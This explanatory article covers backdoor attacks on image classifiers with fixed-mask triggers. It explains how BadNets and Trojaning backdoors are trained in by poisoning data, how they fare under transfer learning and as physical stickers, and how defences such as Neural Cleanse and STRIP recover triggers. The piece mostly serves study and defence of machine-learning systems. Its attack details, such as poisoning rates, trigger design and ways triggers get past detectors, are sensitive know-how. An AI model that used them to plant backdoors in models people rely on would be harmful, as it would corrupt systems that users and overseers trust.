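# Image backdoors with a fixed-mask trigger, and why they often fail to survive transfer learning

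## What is a backdoor in an image classifier, and what is transfer learning?

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into it. The classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly, but when a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an answer the attacker chose. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a backdoored road-sign classifier. It recognised stop signs about as well as a normal classifier did, but usually labelled them as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on them.

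Transfer learning means taking a model that someone else has trained and adapting it to a new task. This saves most of the data and computing needed to train a model from scratch. However, the person who relies on the finished model often had no part in the longest stage of its training, which gives an attacker a chance to insert a backdoor. Adapting the model also changes it, which may damage the backdoor.

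### How an image classifier works

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. A classifier passes these numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds constants, applies a simple non-linear function φ, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. In symbols, aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where a₀ is the picture. In a convolutional network, the early layers slide small grids of weights (filters) across the picture, so one filter can respond to an edge or a patch of colour wherever it appears.

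The smallest network that Gu and colleagues used classifies handwritten digits. Its input is an image of 28 × 28 grey pixels. Two convolutional layers, each followed by an averaging step, reduce the image to 512 numbers. Another layer turns those into 512 new numbers, and the last layer turns these into ten scores, one per digit. The softmax function rescales the scores into probabilities, and the network's answer is the digit with the highest probability.

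A picture's representation at an inner layer is the vector of activations that the picture produces there. The representation just before the last layer matters most because it is the only input to that layer, which is the classification layer. Two pictures with the same 512 numbers at that point will get the same label, however different they look to a person.

During training, the trainer feeds in labelled pictures, a loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. Nobody specifies what a 7 looks like, and the algorithm fits the weights to the labels whether they are true or false. The trainer then checks the network on a validation set, a batch of labelled pictures kept out of training. The digit reader got 99.5% of its test pictures right.

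### What makes it a backdoor

Gu and colleagues define a backdoor by two requirements. The model must reach the accuracy the user demands on the user's own validation pictures, which the attacker never sees, and it must give a different answer from an honestly trained model on pictures that contain the trigger. Validation pictures do not normally contain the trigger, so the user's check does not test the second requirement. The attack is targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives, called the target label, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

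Each requirement has its own measure. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test pictures that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of stamped test pictures (those with the trigger added) that the model assigns to the target label. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write clean accuracy as Pr[f(x) = y] and ASR as Pr[f(T(x)) = target]. Both probabilities are over the test set, where f is the model, y is the correct label for picture x, and T(x) is the stamped picture.

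ASR in this form also counts pictures that already belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier that ignores the trigger has an ASR of 10%, and with two classes it has an ASR of 50%. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports a stricter flip rate, which considers only pictures from other classes and counts those that the model puts in the target class only when the trigger is present. On a two-class test of tissue images (tumour or no tumour), one earlier attack had an ASR of 57% but a flip rate under 2%. An untargeted attack has no target label to count, so researchers usually report how far accuracy falls on stamped pictures.

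Adversarial examples resemble backdoored inputs in that both are altered pictures that a classifier gets wrong. To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes an honestly trained model and searches for a small change to the input that fools it. Gu and colleagues call these bugs in non-malicious models. The attacker has to accept whatever pattern the search finds, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses a pattern first, which can be as simple as a plain yellow square, and trains the model to respond to it. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) identifies reuse as the key difference, because one trigger is meant to work on any picture and in any model poisoned with it. Adversarial patterns that work this broadly exist, but they are less effective. Gu and colleagues also expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated,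 because neural networks are supposed to detect properties of an input and treat it specially.

Data poisoning, the corruption of training data, is a broader category than backdoors, and much of it involves no trigger. Goldblum and colleagues describe attackers who switch labels to make a model worse. Others alter a few training pictures so that their representations cluster around that of one chosen test picture, which the model then misclassifies. These attackers are done once training ends, but a backdoor needs someone to put the trigger on a picture later. The US standards agency NIST (2025) therefore lists backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Backdoors are easier to hide, though. Gu and colleagues compare their attack with an earlier one in which poisoning 10% of the training data made a model misclassify a target class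 99% of the time, which a validation set would have exposed immediately.

### Who can plant one

The least powerful attacker can only add pictures to a training set, for instance by leaving them on websites from which a company gathers its data. This attacker controls those pictures and perhaps their labels, but not the rest of the data, the choice of network or the training settings. NIST treats the case without control of labels separately, as clean-label poisoning. According to Goldblum and colleagues, a 2017 study by Chen and others planted backdoors with only this limited access, using far fewer poisoned pictures than Gu's team had used.

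A company paid to do the training has much more freedom. In Gu and colleagues' setup, the user sends a network design and a dataset and gets back a set of weights. The trainer can add pictures with any labels, change the learning rate, or set weights by hand. But the weights must fit the user's design, which prevents the attacker from adding a second network to detect the trigger, and the trained network must pass the user's accuracy check.

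The third attacker publishes a pretrained model for others to download. This attacker controls the original training but not what happens afterwards. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the victim's data or training procedure, and so must guess the kind of task and the class worth attacking well enough to collect a small set of similar pictures. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, also assume that the publisher can include instructions recommending which layers to leave unchanged, and that users will follow them.

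A single poisoned download could reach many users, and NIST warns that organisations become more exposed to such attacks as they rely more on pretrained models. But the publisher can poison only the pretrained model that the victim adapts, while the other two attackers may be able to poison the final model directly.

### How transfer learning works

Yao and colleagues call the downloaded model the teacher and the model built from it the student. Suppose the teacher has N layers and recognises celebrities, and a firm wants a student that recognises its own employees. The firm copies the teacher's first N − 1 layers, including their weights, and replaces the last layer, which scores celebrities, with a new classification layer that has one output per employee. It then freezes the first K layers, which keeps their weights fixed, and trains the remaining N − K layers on its own labelled photographs.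 Freezing works because the early layers already extract features that are useful for faces in general. It also leaves fewer weights to train, so the firm needs fewer photographs and less computing.

The choice of K gives the main variants:

- With K = N − 1, only the new classification layer learns anything. Researchers call this last-layer training or linear probing.
- With K somewhere in between, the later layers learn too (partial fine-tuning).
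- With K = 0, every layer changes (full fine-tuning).

In partial fine-tuning, the user can either continue training the unfrozen layers from the teacher's weights or reinitialize them and train from scratch. In their transfer experiment, Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers and retrained all the later, fully connected layers from scratch. Reinitializing a layer removes anything an attacker stored in it, while further training may only alter it.

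People also fine-tune a model without changing its classes, to improve it on new pictures. This keeps the old classification layer, including the target label, so the backdoor can survive more easily than when the task changes.

Parameter-efficient methods instead leave the teacher's weights unchanged and train a small number of extra ones. *Layer-Specific Prompt Fusion Discovery via Differentiable Search in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) sorts these methods into three groups: small modules inserted between existing layers, low-rank corrections to the weights, and learned "prompts" that the user feeds in alongside the picture. The best-known low-rank method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices and only B and A are trained. A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix W has 1,048,576 entries, while B and A at rank 2 have 4,096 in total.

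LoRA keeps all the teacher's weights frozen in the student, but it still changes the representation of a given picture, because each corrected layer now computes with W + BA. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares LoRA across all layers with a small trainable module on top of a frozen network, and finds that LoRA alters the representation more. A backdoor that depends on a particular representation therefore may not survive LoRA, even though the teacher's weights are unchanged.

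Hergenröther and Orvieto (2025), in *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models*, measured what the options cost for one mid-sized model, VMamba-B, on a small dataset of 47 kinds of texture:

| Method | Trained parameters | Peak GPU memory | Test accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Last layer only | 48,175 | 11.2 GB | 67.5% |
| LoRA, rank 2 | 740,911 | 67.5 GB | 75.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 87,601,967 | 72.3 GB | 73.3% |

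Hergenröther and Orvieto found that LoRA beat full fine-tuning on five of the six models they tried, while training only the last layer was two to six points less accurate than full fine-tuning. LoRA saved only a little memory on this model, but it could probably save more, since they suspect that their implementation was inefficient.

In 2019, Yao and colleagues could point to Google and Facebook tutorials that recommended training only the last layer. The evidence on which of these methods people use now is patchier. Hergenröther and Orvieto call adapting a pretrained model the de facto standard for building specialised ones, but that doesn't show which method people use. *Attention, Please!* describes full fine-tuning as the most accurate option but "increasingly rare in recent evaluations", and its comparison has no full fine-tuning results for recent large image models such as DINOv3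 and SigLIP2. This evidence covers only how researchers evaluate models, and a hospital or a factory may do something else.

In medical imaging, *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Vision Foundation Models for Atypical vs. Normal Mitosis* (2025) adapts seven pathology models by last-layer training and then by LoRA, and the review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) recommends parameter-efficient methods when full fine-tuning requires too many resources. Jin and colleagues treat full fine-tuning as the more realistic case. They have an interest in that view because they designed an attack to survive full fine-tuning, but it is reasonable for models of moderate size. In the table above, full fine-tuning fitted on a single GPU and took 49 seconds per pass through the data, against 36 for the last layer alone. Frozen or nearly frozen teachers are probably common for very large models, while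 full fine-tuning is still an ordinary choice for smaller ones, so a backdoor has to be judged against both.

The publisher poisons the teacher, and the user then discards its classification layer, the only part with an explicit output for the target label. Yao and colleagues expected this to destroy an ordinary backdoor, so they proposed a "latent" one tied to an internal representation instead. According to Goldblum and colleagues, an ordinary backdoor can still do harm if the user retrains only the last layer, but full fine-tuning almost eliminates it. The layers that respond to the trigger may well be copied to the student even when the label is not.

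## How does the fixed-mask template work, and how does a network learn it?

Poisoned training changes the teacher model's layers, and what a student model inherits depends on those changes. In the standard attack, the attacker pastes one small pattern onto the same area of some training pictures and gives those pictures a false label. Through ordinary training, the network then learns to associate the pattern with that label.

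### Stamping a picture

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, wrote the pasting step as a single formula:

A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

The original picture is x, and the stamped picture is A(x, m, Δ). The pattern Δ is an array of pixel values with the same height, width and colour channels as the original. The mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which applies to red, green and blue alike. At each pixel, the formula keeps the original where m is 0, replaces it with the pattern where m is 1, and mixes the two where m is in between. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) still describe this in *PASTA* as the commonly used way to insert a trigger.

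*BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023) presents a Python toolbox for running backdoor attacks and defences. Its sample code puts a white 3 × 3 square in the bottom right corner of a 32 × 32 picture. The mask is 1 on those nine pixels and 0 on the other 1,015, so the trigger covers 0.9% of the picture. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a pixel of value 0.4 under the square becomes (1 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 × 1 = 1.0. With a mask value of 0.2, the same pixel becomes 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52.

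The trigger's opacity affects both how easily a person can see it and what the network has to learn. With m = 1, the nine pixels are identical in every stamped picture, whatever was underneath. With m = 0.2, each pixel moves by 0.2 × (Δ − x), which is 0.12 for a pixel that started at 0.4 but only 0.02 for one that started at 0.9. The network then has to find a weak, uneven signal against a background that varies from picture to picture.

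The sample code uses a poisoning rate of 5%, so it stamps and relabels 2,500 pictures in a training set of 50,000 and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers don't all count the rate the same way. In Wang and colleagues' description, the attacker stamps some of the existing pictures. Gu and colleagues kept the originals and added stamped copies, so if they add copies of 10% of the pictures, one picture in eleven is stamped.

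The template is "fixed" because the attacker uses the same m and Δ on every picture, both in training and afterwards. The target label, which the attacker uses as the false label, must already be one of the model's outputs.

### Training on the poisoned set

Liu, Qiao and colleagues write the attacker's objective as the sum of two losses. With the target label written as t, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

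Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean pictures + Σ L(f(A(x, m, Δ)), t) over the stamped pictures

Here f is the network with weights θ, y is a picture's correct label, and L is the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability that the network gives to the label in the dataset. Minimising the first sum keeps clean accuracy high, and minimising the second creates the backdoor. The training algorithm treats them as one sum over one dataset, so a trainer who doesn't know about the poisoning will minimise both.

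Suppose a network already gives the right label a probability of 0.98 on every clean picture. Nothing in its training has linked a white square to the target label, so it might give that label a probability of 0.001 on stamped pictures. The loss is then about 0.02 for each clean picture and 6.9 for each stamped one. With 47,500 clean pictures and 2,500 stamped ones, the clean pictures add about 960 to the total loss and the stamped ones about 17,300. Nearly all of the loss that training can still remove therefore comes from the stamped pictures, although they make up only one in twenty.

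The white square is the only thing that all the stamped pictures share and the clean ones lack, so a network that learns to output t whenever the square is present gets both sums close to zero. A rule based on what the pictures show would not work, because the stamped pictures come from many classes and clean pictures of the same things have correct labels. The network could also reduce the loss by memorising 2,500 exceptions, but that would not help on new pictures.

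That rule is easy to learn when the pattern is constant. Every stamped picture has the same pixel values in the same place, so each one pushes the same few weights in the same direction, while the effects of everything else in the pictures tend to average out. One convolutional filter can detect a 3 × 3 square, and the later layers then only have to connect that detector to the target label. Li, Xue and colleagues also point out in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) that the usual triggers differ starkly from the pixels around them, which makes them easier for a network to learn as features.

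The pattern's small size protects clean accuracy, since the object in the picture stays visible. Using a pattern that never occurs naturally also helps, because then the two sums in the objective don't conflict. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner they used was dark in all the clean digits. Wang and colleagues chose a white corner square that didn't appear in their clean pictures and didn't cover any important part of a face or sign.

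Convolutional networks also learn where the trigger belongs. Liu, Qiao and colleagues trained a small one with a 3 × 3 trigger in either the top left corner or the centre, then moved the trigger at test time and found that the attack's success depended on its position. A convolutional filter can respond to a shape anywhere in the picture, but their network ends in two fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each position. The poisoned training probably strengthened the weights for only one position.

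Vision transformers, a newer kind of network, cut a picture into patches and compute how relevant each patch is to the others. Liu, Qiao and colleagues found them less sensitive to the trigger's position, as a trigger trained into one patch still worked in neighbouring patches, especially if it was strong. By training with the trigger in several places, they produced a backdoor that worked from any patch, with an average success rate of 99.13% over four datasets. An attacker can therefore relax the fixed position, but this requires more elaborate training.

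### The BadNets experiments

Gu and colleagues introduced this attack in 2017 and tested it first on their digit reader. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. They changed the labels in two ways. In the single-target attack, stamped pictures of one digit get the label of one other digit, so a stamped 1 might be labeled 5. They tried all 90 combinations of original digit and new label. In the all-to-all attack, every stamped digit gets the label of the next digit up.

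With the single-pixel trigger, the least successful of the 90 attacks failed on only 0.09% of stamped test pictures. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and for some attacks it fell slightly. The all-to-all attack failed on 0.56% of stamped pictures. The backdoored network's error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network without a backdoor.

The all-to-all result is probably more interesting, because the network has to read the digit before it can give the next one up, so it can't give the same answer every time it detects the bright pixel. Gu and colleagues compare the task to running three networks together: one that reads digits normally, one that reads them with shifted labels, and one that detects the trigger and picks between the other two. A single ordinary network of unchanged design learned to do all of this. So a backdoor's output can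 depend on the picture's content as well as the trigger, even though in the standard template the trigger overrides the content.

These were close to ideal conditions for an attacker. The digits sit on a black background, so even one bright pixel in the corner stands out clearly. Gu and colleagues also controlled the training, and for some attacks they had to change settings such as the learning rate before the training converged. As they added more stamped pictures, the backdoor became more reliable, but accuracy on clean pictures fell. Stamped pictures amounting to 10% of the training set were enough for the attack to succeed.

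Gu and colleagues ran a harder test on road signs, using a detector that finds signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Their dataset had 8,612 photographs. The triggers were the Post-it-sized yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, all about the same size and pasted digitally near the bottom of the sign. Because the dataset gave the outline of each sign, they could scale the trigger to match, but they couldn't correct for the angle. The trigger's pattern stayed the same, but its size and position in the photograph varied with the sign, so the mask wasn't strictly fixed.

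| Network | Stamped stop signs read as speed limits | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

All three triggers worked on more than 90% of stop signs. As Gu and colleagues stress, average clean accuracy stayed close to that of a network without the backdoor, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell with every trigger, including by 12 points with the bomb. A user who checked only the average would probably accept these models, but might become suspicious after checking each class separately.

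In another experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a network on stamped signs with randomly chosen wrong labels. It classified only 1.3% of stamped signs correctly. The sticker might cause some errors just by covering part of the sign, so they also tested the honestly trained network on stamped signs. Its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, so covering the sign accounts for about 8 points of the drop and the backdoor for nearly all the rest. All of this evidence comes from stickers added by computer, except for one photograph of a real stop sign with a real Post-it note.

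### Neurons that respond to the trigger

Gu and colleagues then looked for the backdoor inside the networks. In the digit readers, they found first-layer filters that seemed to detect only the trigger. They found no such filters in the first layer of the road-sign networks. Signs and the stickers on them appear at many sizes and angles, so these networks may build a trigger detector over several layers, as they would for any other complicated shape.

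The trigger was easier to find in the last convolutional layer of a road-sign network. Gu and colleagues compared each neuron's average activation on clean pictures with its average on stamped ones. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the others. The researchers later relied on those three groups when they moved the backdoor to a classifier for Swedish signs.

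Comparing averages shows that the activation of certain neurons is correlated with the trigger, but not that the backdoor depends on them. Wang and colleagues tested this dependence more directly on their own backdoored models. They ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much the trigger changed their activation, kept the top 1%, and set the rest to zero. The attack still worked, so those few neurons are enough to produce the backdoor behavior.

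Their measurements also suggest that backdoor neurons can be somewhat active without the trigger, though they respond much more strongly to it. In a model of German road signs, these neurons had an average activation of 43 on clean pictures and 304 on stamped ones. In a digit model, the averages were 1.2 and 4.7. Their activation on clean pictures matters for fine-tuning, because later training on clean pictures has very little to correct in a neuron that never activates on them.

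### Other kinds of trigger

People can easily notice a white square. According to Abbasi and colleagues, Chen and others proposed blended triggers in 2017 to make the pattern less conspicuous. In the stamping formula, a blended trigger has small mask values, which can extend over the whole picture. Setting m = 0.2 everywhere, for instance, mixes 80% of the original picture with 20% of a second one. The mask and pattern are still the same each time, so this is still a fixed-mask attack.

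Li, Xue and colleagues hid a text message in the lowest bits of the pixel values. Changing the last bit of a colour value moves it by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, and changing the last four moves it by at most 15. With four bits per value, a 32 × 32 colour picture has room for 1,536 characters. The hidden bits are the same in every picture, but the change in brightness varies with the bits they replace. Li, Xue and colleagues expected the loss of contrast to make the backdoor harder to activate, but describe the attack as fairly effective on four datasets.

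The attacker in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, by Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), has a finished model but none of the data used to train it. This attacker keeps a fixed mask and computes the pattern from the model itself:

1. The attacker chooses the mask, such as the outline of the Apple logo.
2. The attacker picks an inner neuron with strong connections to the layer before it, measured by adding up the absolute values of its incoming weights.
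3. Gradient descent adjusts the pixels inside the mask to bring that neuron's activation a closer to a high value v, by minimising (v − a)². Multiplying the gradient by the mask keeps every pixel outside it unchanged.
4. The attacker makes substitute training pictures. For a face model, this means starting from an average face and adjusting it until the model assigns it to a given person with high confidence, then repeating this for each person.
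5. The attacker retrains only the layers after the chosen neuron. Each substitute picture appears once with its own label and once stamped, with the target label.

In Liu, Ma and colleagues' illustration, the third step raises the neuron's activation from 0.1 to 10, which gives the retraining an unusually strong signal to connect to the target label. Across five applications, including faces, speech and text, they report an average success rate of 96.58% on stamped versions of the original data, and 2.35% more errors on clean data. Their face trigger was bigger than the usual corner square, covering 7% of the picture at 70% transparency (a mask value of 0.3).

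They also report that an arbitrary logo hardly worked as a trigger. It had a small effect on many neurons, and no neuron responded strongly enough to be useful. When they found the neurons that reacted most to a given logo and increased the weights from those neurons to the labels, the model reached only 65% accuracy on clean faces and 64% on faces stamped with the logo.

This seems to contradict the BadNets results, where a plain yellow square worked very well. The results probably differ because the attackers trained different layers. Gu and colleagues trained on the full dataset, so their networks could form a new detector for the square. Liu, Ma and colleagues did not retrain the earlier layers and had no original data, so they had to find a pattern the model could already detect. A network can learn almost any constant pattern, but only if training changes the layers that would detect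 it.

Some attacks don't use a fixed mask. WaNet, which Abbasi and colleagues describe, bends the picture slightly instead of pasting anything onto it. Each pixel's new value depends on what was near it in the original, so no constant Δ can reproduce the effect in every picture. Input-aware attacks use a second network, a generator, to make a different trigger for each picture. In the formula, m and Δ would have to depend on x, and a trigger made for one picture can't simply be reused on another.

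The input-aware attack also requires more control over training. Li, Ya and colleagues class the patch, blended and warping attacks as needing only poisoned data, but place the input-aware attack among those where the attacker controls the whole training process, since the stamped pictures may keep changing during training. An attacker who can only add pictures to a public dataset may therefore have to use one of the simpler triggers.

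### Running the formula backwards

The stamping formula is also useful to defenders. Wang and colleagues start with a suspect model and some clean, correctly labelled pictures, and know nothing about the trigger or even whether there is one. They take each output label t in turn and search for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ·|m|, over the clean pictures x

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives the stamped pictures the label t. In the second term, |m| is the sum of all the mask values, so this term penalises large triggers. λ sets the balance between the two, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that more than 99% of the pictures get label t. The attackers they studied used masks of only zeros and ones, but the search allows values in between so that gradient descent can shrink the mask gradually.

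A search like this can find some pattern for any label, even in a clean model, because changing enough of a picture will eventually change the prediction. In a backdoored model, the attacker's trigger is already a shortcut to the target label. If the trigger works, the smallest mask for that label can't be larger than the trigger's own mask, which has |m| = 9 for the solid 3 × 3 square. The other labels have no such shortcut and should need much larger masks.

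Wang and colleagues then test whether any label's mask is unusually small. They find the median mask size and each label's distance from it. They multiply the median of those distances by 1.4826 to estimate the normal spread, then divide each label's distance by that spread to get its anomaly index. For example, if the median mask size is 60 and the median distance is 8, the spread is 11.9, and a label with a mask size of 12 has an anomaly index of 48 / 11.9, or about 4. They flag labels that have an index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median.

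They tested this on six backdoored models and a clean version of each. They had trained a white-square trigger into four of the backdoored models themselves, using Gu and colleagues' method, and the other two came from the Trojaning Attack team. The index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for all the clean ones.

The method was less reliable at identifying the target label. It found the right one each time, but it also flagged 23 uninfected labels in a model that recognised 1,283 people, and one in a Trojaning model. Wang and colleagues argue that this isn't a serious problem, because those labels are also easier to attack than the rest and a user can repair them too. However, the 23 extra labels in the first model still left 24 candidates for the person the attacker meant to impersonate.

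The search also produces a picture of the trigger, which is often smaller than the original:

| Model | Labels | Mask size of the attacker's trigger | Mask size of the recovered trigger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| German road signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, Trojaning square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
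| Faces, Trojaning watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four models, the recovered trigger appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the original, though some pixels were missing or the wrong colour. In the two Trojaning models, it was in a different place, looked quite different and was 6 to 11 times smaller. In all the models, the recovered triggers worked at least as well as the attacker's, because the search optimises for success. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojaning Attack makes a model vulnerable to a wider range of patterns, because it ties the target label to neurons that other patterns can also activate. A defender who recovers a trigger therefore knows one that works, but it may not be the one the attacker uses.

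For the model that recognizes 1,283 people, searching one label took 14.6 seconds on one GPU, and searching all of them took 5.2 hours. Wang and colleagues cut the total to 1.3 hours by stopping the search early and finishing it only for the most suspicious labels and a random sample of the others. On more complicated models, a full search could take up to 17 days.

The method also relies on the attacker having followed the template. A blended trigger with m = 0.2 over a whole 32 × 32 picture has a mask size of 205 instead of 9, so the target label may no longer stand out. Li, Xue and colleagues argue that their invisible triggers get past Neural Cleanse. A backdoor that affects only one class, like Gu and colleagues' stop-sign attack, is also harder to find because the basic search looks for a trigger that works on pictures from every class. Wang and colleagues proposed a way to handle this.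 The search also covers only the model's current labels, so it can't directly test for a target label that will be added later.

*Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (Yao, 2020) describes another defence that uses the constant trigger, called STRIP, which checks pictures one by one. It lays various other pictures over each one and records the model's answers. The answers vary a lot for a clean picture, but the model keeps giving the target label if the picture has a strong trigger. STRIP doesn't need a separate search for each label, but the trigger must be strong enough to still work when other pictures are laid over it.

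In a 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues judge that many classical tools for reverse-engineering triggers are still effective against reusable patches, the kind of attack they were designed for. They find that the same tools struggle with triggers that change from picture to picture, backdoors planted directly in a model's weights, and backdoors that arrive through a compromised pretrained model. This judgement is qualitative and doesn't measure how often a search would catch a plain white square in a large model today.

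*PASTA*, a newer paper by Liu, Qiao and colleagues, reports that its movable trigger is 2.79 times as robust as earlier attacks against three defences made specifically for vision transformers. Neural Cleanse isn't one of those defences, and a movable trigger wouldn't by itself defeat it. A trigger that works anywhere also works in any one fixed place, so a search with a single mask could still find it. A trigger that differs from picture to picture is a more serious obstacle, because there may then be no single small mask and pattern to find.

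## Does the trigger still work as a sticker on a real object?

An attacker who stamps a trigger into the pixels at test time has to alter the picture between the camera and the classifier. A sticker avoids this because the camera records it with the rest of the scene, but the attacker no longer controls exactly which pixels the trigger covers or what values they have. Physical triggers can still work very well, although a backdoor trained on one exact mask often fails when the trigger moves by only a few pixels.

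### What the camera changes

Suppose a square sticker is one tenth as wide as a road sign. When the sign is 60 pixels wide in the picture, the sticker is 6 pixels wide and covers 36 pixels. From twice as far away, the sticker is 3 pixels wide and covers only 9 pixels. If the network learned the 6-pixel version, at least three quarters of the pixels that carried the trigger in training now show something else. The sticker also moves across the picture as a car approaches the sign, and it looks narrower from the side, about half as wide at 60 degrees from head-on.

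In the stamping formula, a leaf in front of the sticker sets part of the mask m to 0, and blur turns the mask's sharp edge into values between 0 and 1. Lighting changes the pattern Δ instead, so a white sticker with a pixel value of 1.0 in sunlight might have a value of 0.4 in shade.

*BadCLIP++* (2026), which attacks models that learn from several kinds of data together, such as pictures and text, tested printed stickers resembling QR codes on more than ten kinds of object, including apples, cabbages and dishes. Printing caused uneven colours, jagged edges and small errors in size. The researchers then varied the lighting, distance and camera angle, bent and rotated the stickers, and covered parts of the scene.

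Some systems undo part of this variation by finding the sign or face, cropping the picture around it and resizing the crop. Enlarging the 30-pixel sign to 60 pixels makes the sticker 6 pixels wide again and puts it back in roughly the same place, though with only 3 pixels of real detail across its width. A physical trigger should therefore be easier to use against a classifier that receives these crops than against one that receives the whole scene.

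### The Post-it photograph

Gu and colleagues tested their road-sign backdoor on a real object by sticking an ordinary yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographing it. The network classified the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The 95% is the probability the network gave its answer for this one photo, so it isn't comparable to the 90.3% success rate on digitally stamped stop signs.

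The photograph shows that a backdoor trained on digital squares can respond to a paper one. We can learn very little from it about how often this happens, because a note that worked only half the time could easily work on a single try. The note also may not have caused the error. The network misclassified about 12% of clean stop signs, and Gu and colleagues report no result for the same sign without the note.

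The test was also easier than it would be for a strictly fixed mask, because the squares in the training pictures varied in size and position.

### Moving a pasted trigger

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) tested what happens without that variety in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel pictures of animals and vehicles, and stamped a 3 × 3 black and grey square in the same corner of a quarter of the training pictures. The attack succeeded on 100% of test pictures with the square in that corner, but the success rate fell below 50% when they moved the square by two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the picture's width.

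They then left the square in place and changed the brightness of its grey pixels, which started at 128 on a scale of 0 to 255. The success rate fell sharply when the pixels were darker but changed little when they were brighter. Poor light may therefore be a bigger problem for an attacker than bright light, at least with a trigger like this one.

The way they prepared the training pictures probably made the backdoor more sensitive to position. They shifted and cropped the pictures at random, which is common practice, but stamped the trigger afterwards. The square therefore stayed in the same place while the animals and vehicles moved around, and the network was never trained to recognise it anywhere else.

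This sensitivity also gives users a simple defence, which the team's shorter paper, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), also reports. Flipping each picture left to right before classifying it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 1% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Shrinking the picture by four pixels and placing it at random on a black background also brought the success rate below 2%, but lowered clean accuracy by about three to four points. With a shrink of only two pixels, the success rate was still 23% on one network and 15% on the other. Flipping did nothing against another attack in the same tests, whose trigger was symmetrical.

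All of these tests moved or altered the trigger digitally. They suggest that a backdoor with a strictly fixed trigger would work poorly in front of a camera, but they don't measure how well the trigger works on a real object.

### Photographs of worn objects

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, measured this using face recognition. They photographed 10 volunteers with a phone, indoors and outdoors, without a trigger (535 photographs) and wearing each of seven trigger objects (2,670 photographs). They then adapted three pretrained face models to recognise the volunteers, with triggers and false labels on 25% of the training photographs, and tested the models on other photographs from the collection. The success rates below are averages over ten runs, each with a different volunteer as the target.

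| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

Models without a backdoor scored 10%, the chance level for ten classes. Clean accuracy stayed at 98% or higher on VGG16 for every trigger except the earrings. It fell further on the other two models, to about 90% with the dots and between 90% and 93% with the tattoos. A user who knew that a model without a backdoor reached 99% or 100% might notice the drop.

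The earrings failed because of where people wear them. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings to the middle of the face, the success rate on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. When they moved the sunglasses down to the neck, the sunglasses' success rate fell from 99% to 81%. A map of the image regions that most influenced the earring model's decisions also showed that the model relied mainly on the face.

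When the trigger is off the face, a high success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model is responding to the object. On DenseNet, sunglasses at the neck still had a 100% success rate, but clean accuracy dropped to 82%. Wenger and colleagues think that such a model can't make good use of the trigger, so it learns to connect ordinary facial features with the target label and gives that label to some clean faces too.

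The pretrained layers may explain part of this. Wenger and colleagues replaced the last layer of each face model and trained only the last two layers, so the earlier layers still extracted the features that help to tell faces apart, which don't include earrings. They also planted the backdoor in the student during transfer learning, so their results don't show whether a physical trigger would survive if the teacher were poisoned instead.

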